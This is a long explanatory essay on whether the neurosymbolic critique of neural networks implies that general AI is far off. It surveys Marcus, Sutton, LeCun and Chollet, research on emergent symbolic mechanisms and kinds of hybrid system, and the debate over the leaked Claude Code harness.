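# Does needing symbolic components mean general AI is far off?

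## Neural networks, symbolic methods and why some researchers want both

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. Both approaches are long-established, and a system that uses both is called a hybrid. Much of the interest in hybrids comes from some researchers' claim that neural networks alone, however large, will never reach general AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. These researchers hold that symbolic components are also necessary. People often take this view, called the neurosymbolic critique, as a reason to expect that general AI is decades away. Whether it supports that forecast depends on what the missing components are, how well engineers understand them and how hard they are to add to neural networks.

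### What a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity that reaches it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network gives suitable outputs for its inputs. The usual algorithm, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. What the network learns about cats or grammar is stored in these weights rather than in rules written by a person.

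*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that this basic idea has not changed since the field began. The size of the networks, the training methods and the arrangement of the units have changed. A large language model (LLM) is a very large network that learns from trillions of tokens of text (words, parts of words or symbols) to predict the next token from the ones before it. Developers then train it further, for instance to follow instructions and to work through problems in written steps.

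### Symbol manipulation and the identity example

Ordinary software runs on symbolic methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of the critique, breaks symbol manipulation into four elements in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), all familiar from school algebra. Variables are placeholders such as x and y. Instances are particular values, such as 3. A binding ties a variable to an instance, so that x currently equals 3. Operations, such as addition, act on the variables whatever their current values. Together they allow a relationship like y = x + 2, which gives 5 when x is 3 and 4,819 when x is 4,817. It works for 4,817 even if no one has tried that number before, because the operation does not depend on past experience.

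Marcus's standard illustration of what a network may lack goes back to his work of 1998. Take a simple network, a multilayer perceptron, and train it to copy four-digit binary numbers, but show it only even ones: 0010, 1000, 1010, 0100. A person soon sees the rule f(x) = x. The network learns its training examples perfectly and then does this:

| Input | The rule f(x) = x gives | The network typically gives |
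|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies unfamiliar even numbers correctly but gets odd ones wrong. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the last output unit has only been trained to output 0. Each output unit has its own weights, so what the first three learned about copying does not carry over to the fourth. Marcus reports that extra layers did not help, but adds that such results depend heavily on how one sets up the problem.

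The example illustrates the worry well, but it is dated. It concerned small networks of one simple type and does not show what current models can do.

### Search and formal verifiers

Two symbolic techniques are especially relevant here. The first is search, which means working systematically through possible moves, plans or proofs until one meets the goal. Suppose the task is to measure out four litres with a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap. A program lists every state it can reach in one step, then every state it can reach from those, dropping repeats. After six steps it finds the answer: fill the five, pour into the three, empty the three, pour the remaining two litres across, refill the five, top up the three. There are at most 24 combinations of whole litres, so the program can easily check them all. This is impractical for much bigger problems. Go has about 10^170 positions,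 according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), so Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to select the moves worth searching. Search is about as old as AI itself. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), traces AI research on reasoning back to Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that searched for proofs in logic.

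A formal verifier checks a solution that something else has found. For example, a proof checker given the premises "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it rains" accepts the conclusion "so the street is wet", because the step matches one of its permitted rules. If the second premise is instead "the street is wet" and the conclusion is "so it rains", the checker rejects the proof because no rule permits that step. It checks a million-line proof the same way, one line at a time. Other verifiers check code against a specification, such as "the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order". The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a formal language with its own proof checker, in 1967. By 1976 a doctoral student had used it to check a whole textbook on the foundations of analysis.

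### The critique at full strength

Marcus argues that intelligence needs abstract knowledge that applies to unfamiliar cases. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour and even if the drink has yet to be invented. In his view, neural networks are good at memorising examples and filling the gaps between them, but unreliable beyond them. Symbolic operations over variables extend beyond the examples by construction, and he knows of no other machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably. But these operations don't account for learning on their own, and neural networks excel at it, so he concludes that a capable system needs both.

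Marcus goes further and argues that AI systems will "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model, unless they reason over detailed, structured models of the world. When GPT-2 was given a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number remaining at seventeen. Marcus was writing about "robust" AI, which he considers a more modest goal than general AI. If robust AI requires symbols, general AI presumably does too.

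The weak point in this argument is the step from "no other known machinery" to "no other machinery". In the more recent *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) are more careful. They reject the idea that scaling is enough and call hybrids the most promising path, but do not call them the only one.

Many AI researchers shared this critique in early 2025. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic. Only slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents took the questions on reasoning, so this is the opinion of roughly 160 people, and it is hard to know what "half" would mean in practice. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% in the same study thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general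 AI. Both figures predate the advances of 2026.

### The dispute

The best-known argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then stalled, and general methods that could use ever more computation did better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human knowledge of chess.

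Sutton's essay does not quite support rejecting symbolic methods as a whole, though people often cite it for that. He argues against knowledge that people write in by hand, as the Cyc project did with common sense. Search procedures and proof checkers are different from such knowledge, and Sutton names search, along with learning, as a method that keeps improving with more computation. Sutton himself more or less draws the wider conclusion, however. He told Nature in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American's reprint. Marcus had already answered that Sutton's examples all come from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended. That answer was stronger in 2020 than it is now, since LLMs can handle a great variety of open-ended tasks.

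Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, has a more technical objection. He told Communications of the ACM in *Neurosymbolic AI* that backpropagation basically needs every module in a system to be differentiable. A small change to a weight must produce a small, measurable change in the output, or the algorithm cannot determine which way to adjust the weight. The output of an if–then rule instead stays the same and then jumps. LeCun also saw no need for a special symbol mechanism, since brains have patterns of neural activity and no discrete symbols.

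LeCun seems to be wrong, or at least out of date, on the engineering point. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, list as a misconception the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable, because only the neural part needs the error signal and several methods supply one without using the symbolic solver's internals. LeCun also told an audience in April 2026 that LLMs are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

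A third position is that symbols matter but people don't have to add them. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun asked whether deep learning systems can learn to manipulate symbols on their own. Marcus replied in Noema, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, that even considering this was "a monumental concession". Researchers have since examined the internal workings of the networks.

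*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Llama3-70B on sequences of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB. Marcus and his co-workers had used the ABB pattern in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants manipulate symbols. After two examples, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. The researchers traced three stages in the model's processing by transplanting internal activity from one problem to another. Early layers turn each token into an abstract variable, A or B. Middle layers predict which variable comes next. Later layers look up the token bound to that variable. These mechanisms, which no one designed into the model, are close to Marcus's four elements.

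In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) then trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns. One was a plain multilayer perceptron, the type in Marcus's example. In their hardest test, which is close to his, each token appeared in only one role during training, always as A or always as B, and the roles were swapped at test time. The perceptron's accuracy dropped with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but it generalised perfectly with 10,000. Variety in the training data mattered most, and the design of the network hardly mattered. Li and Webb acknowledge that these were small models on controlled tasks, and that the models reproduced only part of the mechanism found in Llama.

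McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from larger models and less artificial tasks in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They tested whether a network's internal vector for a sentence such as "cats chase dogs" amounts to a set of words paired with roles. In their formula, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, each f is a vector for a word (cats), each r is a vector for its role (subject), ⊗ binds the two, and W and b only reshape the sum. In a range of networks, including seven LLMs, replacing the real vectors with ones from this formula barely changed the networks' behaviour. They could also edit the structure. For example, moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" makes the network behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

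This gives both camps some support. Symbolic structure does seem to matter, and training alone seems able to produce at least some of it, though how much is less certain. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks show these abilities only after training on material from symbolic systems, such as language, code and mathematics. They also note that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation could still disrupt an LLM's behaviour, and that LLMs need far more text than the 10 to 100 million words from which a person learns a language.

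### Hybrids in 2026

Developers built hybrids while the argument went on. Marra and colleagues describe symbolic methods as already central to the development of frontier models, the most capable of the day, both in answering questions and in training. When answering a question, a model can use structured search, a solver, a theorem prover or a proof checker for work it cannot do reliably alone. The same tools can help produce training data. For example, a proof checker can separate a model's correct proofs from its faulty ones, and developers train the model on the result. Marcus now counts Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, though that leaves open whether such a system is the hybrid his critique calls for.

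It remains open whether neural networks could have reached general AI without help from symbolic methods, but forecasters do not have to wait for the answer. The need for symbolic components can delay general AI only if the critics are right that it exists, so forecasters need to estimate only how long the delay would be in that case.

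## Set out the argument for long timelines and the reply to it

### From a missing component to a distant date

The inference from the neurosymbolic critique to a late date for general AI has four steps:

1. Neural networks alone will not reach general AI.
2. General AI therefore needs a hybrid system, in which symbolic components work alongside the networks.
3. Building that hybrid will take a long time.
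4. So general AI is far off.

People who argue this way often leave premise 3 unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that something is missing, not how long it would take to supply. A car with no engine and a car with no petrol both fail to start, but fitting an engine takes much longer than filling a tank.

"A long time" in premise 3 should also mean extra time, compared with how long general AI would take if it didn't need a symbolic component. Suppose general AI needs ten more years of work on memory and reliability in any case, and engineers can build the hybrid during those years. Then needing a hybrid adds no delay, even if building it is hard.

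The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is also weaker than it looks. LeCun thinks LLMs are not enough, but he sees no need for a special symbol mechanism. The Decoder's list of shortcomings from the AAAI panel's report includes long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past episodes and causal reasoning. A symbolic planner might help with planning, but continuous learning doesn't obviously require symbols.

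The AAAI survey, in which 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI, is probably the best evidence that many researchers accept the first two premises. Respondents were more divided on the symbolic share of human-level reasoning than the headline figure of 61.8% suggests. Of those who answered, 24.8% put the minimum at three-quarters or more, while 38.2% put it at a quarter or less. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the survey probably included few people from the laboratories that build the largest models.

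The survey gives no evidence for or against premise 3, because none of its questions about general AI covered when it would arrive. They covered scaling, a pause in research (70% were against one) and public control of the resulting systems (82% were in favour). A respondent who expects the missing idea next year and one who expects it next century would both be in the 76% who doubt scaling. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. A researcher who counts an LLM with a code interpreter as a current approach is rejecting more than a researcher who counts only the network itself.

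### The add-on argument

Opponents of the inference can accept premises 1 and 2 and still expect general AI soon. Their reply, the add-on argument, runs as follows:

1. The symbolic components that general AI needs already exist, and engineers understand them well.
2. The leading laboratories have the money, staff and computing power to add them.
3. Laboratories adopt what works.
4. So the need for symbolic components will delay general AI only a little.

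The first premise has considerable support. Search and proof checking go back to the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers also have mature solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. AAAI describes their use in checking computer hardware, software and the safety of communications protocols.

Marcus himself provides some of the best support for the other two. In a published 2023 exchange with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow, Marcus said that the data problems were solved and the computing problems mostly solved, which left "mostly a matter of software". He added that good ideas now spread very quickly. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017 and was everywhere by 2023. Diffusion, a method for generating images, spread through the field within months.

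He has since described laboratories doing more or less what the add-on argument predicts. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* (2026), he attributes most of the progress of the last couple of years to the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that runs its tool calls and checks its outputs. He says this software, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, "is really symbolic AI". According to the summary accompanying *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), from the software-testing company Antithesis, he also says that the big companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while maintaining in public that scaling will be enough.

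Marcus means this as a point against pure scaling, but it helps his opponents at least as much. If laboratories add symbolic tools while denying that they need them, reluctance is unlikely to cause much delay. His claim about "most of the progress" is harder to accept, because he offers no measurement for it and the models inside the harness also improved over the same period.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes the published argument closest to the add-on argument. Alexander responds to the claim that LLMs can never become general AI, that a "new paradigm" is necessary, and that general AI is therefore too distant to worry about. He thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because it also depends on how much of the present approach a new paradigm would replace.

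To show this, he arranges past discoveries as a family tree. Neural networks come first, in the 1950s, followed by multilayer perceptrons (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and reasoning in written steps (2024). If the mistake came with the transformer, as LeCun and Marcus usually suggest, its replacement can still build on the earlier discoveries. Marcus, for example, would keep deep learning and combine it with something else. Alexander then estimates the wait for the next such discovery from the age of earlier ones, and gets years rather than many decades.

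Alexander also expects a new method to spread quickly once someone finds it. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the large computers now exist. If scaling stalls, he foresees "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it stopped.

Alexander's argument is about new paradigms in general and applies only partly to symbolic components. A proof checker is a finished tool in daily use, so laboratories would not even have to develop a proposal. But the "few months" depend on one of the available proposals being right, and the essay gives little reason to think so. He also expects laboratories to leave new paradigms alone for as long as scaling keeps producing gains, but the harness suggests that they don't wait when an addition requires few resources.

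The add-on argument also rests on an unstated premise, that the parts are easy to join. Marcus told Booch that integrating them into a whole was "a huge huge unsolved problem". Booch was even more pessimistic and expected general AI to take a few generations. He had studied Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete artificial mind, and had noticed that their builders always think they have found the right design but turn out to have much more to do. He expected interesting progress within a decade on memory, planning and the other parts of a mind, but said that nobody knew how to arrange them into a whole.

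Both men were speaking when ChatGPT was new. Booch's historical point still gives some reason for caution about any forecast, but it isn't evidence about symbolic components in particular.

### What happens if tools can fill the gap

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from June 2024, makes a more careful version of the argument for long timelines. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think precisely, step by step, and to do so in unfamiliar situations. LLMs of the time seemed to lack this ability. They did badly at scheduling meetings, solving the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark and planning how to rearrange coloured blocks. They did even worse on the block problems when researchers disguised them by changing the words, for example by letting one object "feast" another.

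The writer asks whether this limitation is real and, if so, whether scaling will remove it or tools and surrounding software can work around it. Timelines lengthen only if it is real and neither remedy works. Even then, the conclusion is that general AI is "at least one significant breakthrough away", which could mean three years or thirty years.

The add-on argument applies to the condition about tools. If an LLM could not plan, but could translate a planning problem into the input format of a classical planner and read off the answer, the critics would be right about neural networks alone, but the date of general AI would hardly move. In mid-2024 the evidence on such workarounds was mixed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had got very good results on ARC using GPT-4o with a Python interpreter, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI, early attempts to turn LLMs into agents by wrapping software around them,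 had disappointed. The writer gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with tools, would get as far as original AI research, and stressed how uncertain that estimate was.

The same writer revised this estimate within months. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an LLM that works through problems at length before answering, and *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) reports how it did on the tests that had seemed most damaging:

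| Test | Earlier LLMs | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Block problems, ordinary wording | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| Block problems, disguised wording | 4.3% at best | 52.8% |
| ARC puzzles, public set | 9% (GPT-4o) | 21.2% |

The disguised block problems are the strongest evidence, since a model cannot have solved them by remembering similar examples. The ARC result is weaker evidence for o1-preview's approach, because an ordinary LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also reached 21%. The scheduling results could no longer be used as evidence, because a reader had found that the test was full of errors, including a problem whose official solution relied on a travel time that the question never gave.

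In a later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the writer considers the question answered and sees no fundamental architectural limit that will stop LLMs from reaching general AI. The summary gives 80% confidence, up from the earlier 65%, that if progress continues as expected, LLMs will do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people.

The gains behind this change of mind came from o1-preview itself and from the extra computation it spent on each answer, not from an attached planner. They count against the claim that neural networks alone will not suffice, but they don't support the add-on argument, because they show little about how easily engineers can add the missing parts if that claim is true. One commenter on the revised post made the related objection that LLMs work within software that people build for them, and that much of a general AI's intelligence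 might have to sit in that software, which could prove harder to get right than reasoning in language.

### Two believers in hybrids

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, is as firm as Marcus in rejecting the idea that LLMs will scale to general AI. In 2024 he thought they would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became. According to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributes some of their apparent progress to brittle fixes by human annotators. He favours combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that fits the examples it has seen. He therefore accepts that networks alone will fail and that a hybrid is necessary, yet he expects general AI around 2030 or in the early 2030s.

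In his interview with Will Wilson, as Antithesis summarises it, Marcus says general AI still requires several breakthroughs: better ways to build world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to induce structured representations from raw data. He believes these will take at least a decade, which means 2036 at the earliest.

Chollet's position shows that a late date does not follow from the critique. It doesn't show that his own date is right, and anyone relying on that date needs separate reasons to think that program synthesis will work at the necessary scale. The two forecasts are also closer than the rhetoric around them suggests. Chollet's early 2030s is only a few years before Marcus's 2036, although Marcus gives 2036 as the earliest date and sets no latest one.

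Some of that distance may come from different definitions of general AI. In the exchange with Booch, Marcus defined it as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Chollet emphasizes solving unfamiliar problems, and a system could plausibly do that some years before it became as reliable as a person.

Marcus also thinks AI could advance quickly once someone finds the key ideas, though he said nobody knows how many are missing or when they will come. He reminded Booch that biologists spent years on the mistaken idea that genes were made of proteins. Then Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944, Watson and Crick had its structure by 1953, and Kary Mullis had worked out how to copy it in quantity by 1983. Marcus added that even if general AI needed seven discoveries and they came once a decade, it would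 still arrive within 75 years. He was granting those numbers to someone more pessimistic for the sake of argument, so 75 years is a poor forecast.

### Whether the reply answers Marcus

Marcus's reasons for expecting a long wait go back to *The Next Decade in AI*, where a hybrid architecture is only the first of four steps towards robust AI. The others are large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models. Laboratories could take some of what he asks for from the shelf, but not all of it:

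| Step | What Marcus asks for | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid architecture | Symbol manipulation together with learning | Code interpreters, planners and solvers that a neural network can call |
| Knowledge | A large store of facts about the world, some of them abstract and causal | Hand-built collections such as Cyc, and whatever an LLM has absorbed from text |
| Reasoning | Reliable conclusions from that knowledge | Solvers and theorem provers, for problems that someone has stated formally |
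| Cognitive models | An internal, updatable account of which things exist, what they are like and how they relate | Models of small worlds that a programmer has defined in advance |

Cognitive models matter most to Marcus. He compares them to a video game's records of a character's location, health and possessions, which change with every move. He told GPT-2 that he had left some clothes at a dry cleaner the day before and had not collected them, then asked where they were. It answered that they were at "my mom's house". GPT-2 had correctly supplied a place, but had kept no record of where the clothes went. Current LLMs handle such questions easily, so the example now mainly illustrates what he means by a cognitive model.

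Programmers have known how to write this kind of record for half a century. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, kept a model of a set of stacked blocks and reasoned about it. But Winograd had decided beforehand that its world would consist of blocks. Marcus wants a system that can enter an unfamiliar situation, work out what to keep track of and build the model itself, and laboratories cannot buy or download a component that does this.

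In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus makes the same distinction when discussing a recent success. He reports an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University with a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece under fixed rules. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best neural model trained to control robots. On a four-block version it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed altogether. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

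Marcus has wanted this sort of result for decades, but he still calls the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point". The Tufts researchers built their system for this purpose, and he wants a general one "that can induce what is needed for the particular occasion". He says something similar about Claude Code, which impresses him but still makes plenty of mistakes.

So the add-on argument answers only a simplified version of Marcus's view, that general AI must be decades away because LLMs lack a planner or a proof checker. Laboratories can add a planner, and they have begun to. The argument does not answer the fuller view, that nobody yet knows how to make a machine form its own structured models from experience. Its first premise is false in that case because the needed component does not exist.

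That still does not show that needing symbolic components makes general AI far off. Marcus bases his ten-year timeline on a claim about learning, and the problem he describes would be just as hard to solve with neural networks alone. The need for symbols may add hardly any delay if networks can form such models through training, as they seem to form simple symbolic mechanisms. It could add a long delay if the models have to be explicitly symbolic and nobody can get a machine to learn them. The add-on argument is therefore strong if the critics would accept an LLM with good tools as a hybrid, and much weaker if they mean a system that constructs its own symbols and rules.

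## Establish which kind of hybrid the critic says is needed

A critic who says general AI needs a hybrid could mean any of several quite different systems. Some have been in everyday use for years and others barely exist, so the delay the critique implies depends on which one the critic means.

### Five ways to join the parts

The loosest connection is a model that calls a tool. The model writes a request as text, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a deliberately trivial example. An LLM that cannot count the r's in a word can still write a line of Python that counts them. A better LLM could count them unaided, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times more. The Python interpreter already existed, as did the planners and solvers that LLMs now call in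 the same way, but developers had to invent a request format and ways to teach a model when to use it.

The neural and symbolic parts are more tightly integrated when a network guides a symbolic search. AlphaGo's search program keeps an explicit tree of positions and passes each new one to its networks. The networks estimate how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and the program uses these estimates to choose which branches to explore. Tree search and the rules of Go were already available, but DeepMind had to work out how to train networks whose estimates were good enough to rely on. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) call this tight integration of networks and search the core inventive step behind AlphaGo and its successors. The rules stay as programmers wrote them, and only the networks learn.

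A symbolic program can also supply the training signal. The network then learns from worked solutions, or just from verdicts of right or wrong. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe LOGIPT, in which an LLM learns to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a logic solver. Here too the solver already existed, and the work was in getting enough problems into formal language and turning the solver's output into useful training examples. After training, the LLM can run without the solver, so symbolic methods could be essential for building general AI but absent from the finished system.

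Joint training goes further, because the network's error signal depends on a logical rule. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) uses the rule that people in a mathematics department are happy only if they have coffee or a publication. Suppose a network estimates from a camera image that someone in the department is happy with probability 0.9, has coffee with probability 0.5 and has a publication with probability 0.2. The rule is broken only if the person is happy with neither coffee nor a publication. If the three facts are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the rule holds with probability 0.64. If the designers know that the rule is true, they can train the network to push 0.64 towards 1, for instance by raising its estimate for coffee. The network then learns something about coffee without anyone having labelled it in the image.

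Probabilities pass forward from the network to the logic, and corrections pass back. Logic programming and backpropagation already existed, but researchers had to invent a common mathematical language for them. De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that do this in some form, such as DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to a probabilistic logic language. But in the coffee example, a person still has to write the rule and decide that "coffee" is one of the symbols.

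The most demanding kind of hybrid would invent its own symbols and programs. The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez describes a route towards it in *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI* (2025). The system trains a network a little, extracts a rule from it, reasons with the rule, puts the result back into the network and repeats. From pictures of block towers, it might learn that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. It could reuse the rule for handwritten digits, even though nothing in the image of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. Researchers can already extract rules from small networks, for instance as decision trees. But Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for a network the size of an LLM, so he would extract rules from small parts of a network during training.

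These five kinds only partly match the field's usual taxonomy, which the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture. Kautz has six types, and his labels show which part contains or feeds the other. AlphaGo is Symbolic[Neural], a network inside a symbolic search. A network that calls a symbolic engine is Neural[Symbolic], and one that learns from a symbolic program's output is Neural:Symbolic→Neural. Joint training falls under two types, depending on whether the logic remains separate or becomes part of the network's structure. The remaining type covers networks that only take in and produce symbols such as words, so it includes even a plain LLM. Systems that invent their own symbols have no separate type, because Kautz classifies systems by how their parts fit together, not by where the symbols come from.

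### Broad and strict definitions

Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". Chiatti and colleagues say that the symbolic component "can, in fact, be any computer program", and they count LLMs with tools, the AlphaGo family and networks trained to respect the laws of physics as neurosymbolic. They even describe commercial products as "implicitly neurosymbolic" when ordinary "glue code" connects and constrains the neural parts.

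De Smet and De Raedt prefer what they call the original and stricter meaning, which they take from Garcez and his colleague Luís Lamb. On this view, the field combines neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning "in a principled way". They turn it into a formula:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

φ is a rule and ω is one way the world might be, such as being happy and having coffee but no publication. The logic function l is 1 if the rule holds in that case and 0 if it doesn't, although some systems allow values in between. The belief function b is the weight the network gives that case. The integral multiplies l by b for each case and adds up the results, and m specifies how to add when there are too many cases to list. With eight cases, the integral is an ordinary sum, which gives the 0.64 above.

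An LLM that calls a calculator doesn't fit this definition. The calculator returns an answer, but the LLM's probabilities don't help determine whether any rule is true. De Smet and De Raedt report that this strict view dominates the field's own journal and conference. But the same specialists also use the word in the broad sense for other purposes. Garcez and Lamb, for example, co-wrote the RAIL paper with 15 others. Using the word both ways causes problems only when someone bases a forecast on it.

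### The dispute over Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The leak, which Anthropic confirmed, contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. The code showed exactly how a leading laboratory had surrounded its model with ordinary software.

Marcus took it as vindication. That April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". At its centre, he said, is a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, which is largely an if–then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thought John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, the founders of symbolic AI, would have recognised it at once. He concluded that Anthropic had turned to neurosymbolic AI when it needed reliability, and that this, rather than scaling, was why Claude Code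 was better.

Several readers replied that this was just software. Nearly every program has conditionals and loops, and nobody calls a payroll system symbolic AI because it has a branch for overtime. If such code is enough to make a system a hybrid, commercial chatbots were hybrids from the start, and the critique never applied to any product people used.

Marcus's figures come from a blog post he linked to, *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which presents them as evidence of bad engineering without explaining how they were counted. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives the same numbers, probably from the same online discussion, and describes the 486 as cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many paths run through a piece of code, whether that code runs an AI agent or a payroll system. According to the blog post, the long function runs the agent's loop but also handles interruptions,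 usage limits, cloud logins, plug-ins and switches between models, which is mostly housekeeping. The best-known pattern matching in the leak, a line that looks for swear words to detect frustrated users, is in a different file.

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study of the code, traces the core to a simple loop in a file called query.ts, which every version of the product uses. The paper follows the task "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts" through this loop. The loop sends the task and its context to the model, which might respond with a request to run the test. The surrounding software checks whether it has permission, runs the test and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the output and requests its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The file print.ts is probably not the kernel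 of the whole system. Its name suggests that it serves the "--print" option, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, runs Claude Code without a user at the keyboard.

Marcus is right that a deterministic loop surrounds the model and that the model can do nothing outside it, but he seems to be wrong about what the loop contributes. Liu and colleagues find that the model decides what to do and the software carries it out, with no explicit planner directing the model's reasoning. The if–then branches determine whether a command may run, but they don't work out why a test failed.

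His claim that the symbolic part is what makes Claude Code better is also hard to support. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, a command line. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models and dates, so they are only rough evidence, but they suggest that hundreds of branches are not essential. The paper also cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues automatically improved a similarly minimal harness until it reached 71.9% on the same test. The gain came from better tools, long-term memory and intermediate software, while changing only the model's standing instructions did not help. So the harness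 matters, but perhaps less for its control logic than for what it lets the model use. Even Mini-SWE-Agent's single command line can start a compiler, a test suite or a solver.

Marcus makes a better argument in the same post, where he also counts Code Interpreter, the feature that lets ChatGPT write and run Python, as neurosymbolic. He says that when a model calls code, symbolic AI does an important part of the work. Garcez makes almost the same distinction. He says that a network isn't neurosymbolic just because it's written in Python, or an LLM just because it takes in and produces symbols. But when an LLM writes a program and the system executes it, he accepts that the combination is neurosymbolic. By that test, print.ts is irrelevant, and Claude Code qualifies because it runs code.

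### Why the definition decides the delay

If calling tools is enough, laboratories met the requirement years ago, and it cannot delay general AI any further. Marcus more or less accepts this for the first of his four steps, the hybrid architecture, which he says "has already come to pass". By this standard Claude Code is a hybrid, so a critic cannot blame its remaining faults on the absence of symbols.

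If only joint training or self-invented symbols will do, the add-on argument fails, because laboratories have no finished component to add. Joint training works when someone has written suitable rules, but nobody has rules for everything a general AI would need to know. A system that invents its own rules would solve that problem, but it is the kind of hybrid that researchers are furthest from building.

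But this stricter requirement needs a stronger argument. Marcus's original case was for operations over variables, and a Python program provides those whether or not anyone trained it jointly with a network. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus allowed in principle for neural networks that manipulate symbols themselves, and criticized those that don't. To show that general AI needs joint training or self-invented symbols, a critic must explain why an LLM that can write and run any program would still fall short. Marcus answers that such an LLM could not build its own models of unfamiliar situations, which is a point about learning rather than symbols.

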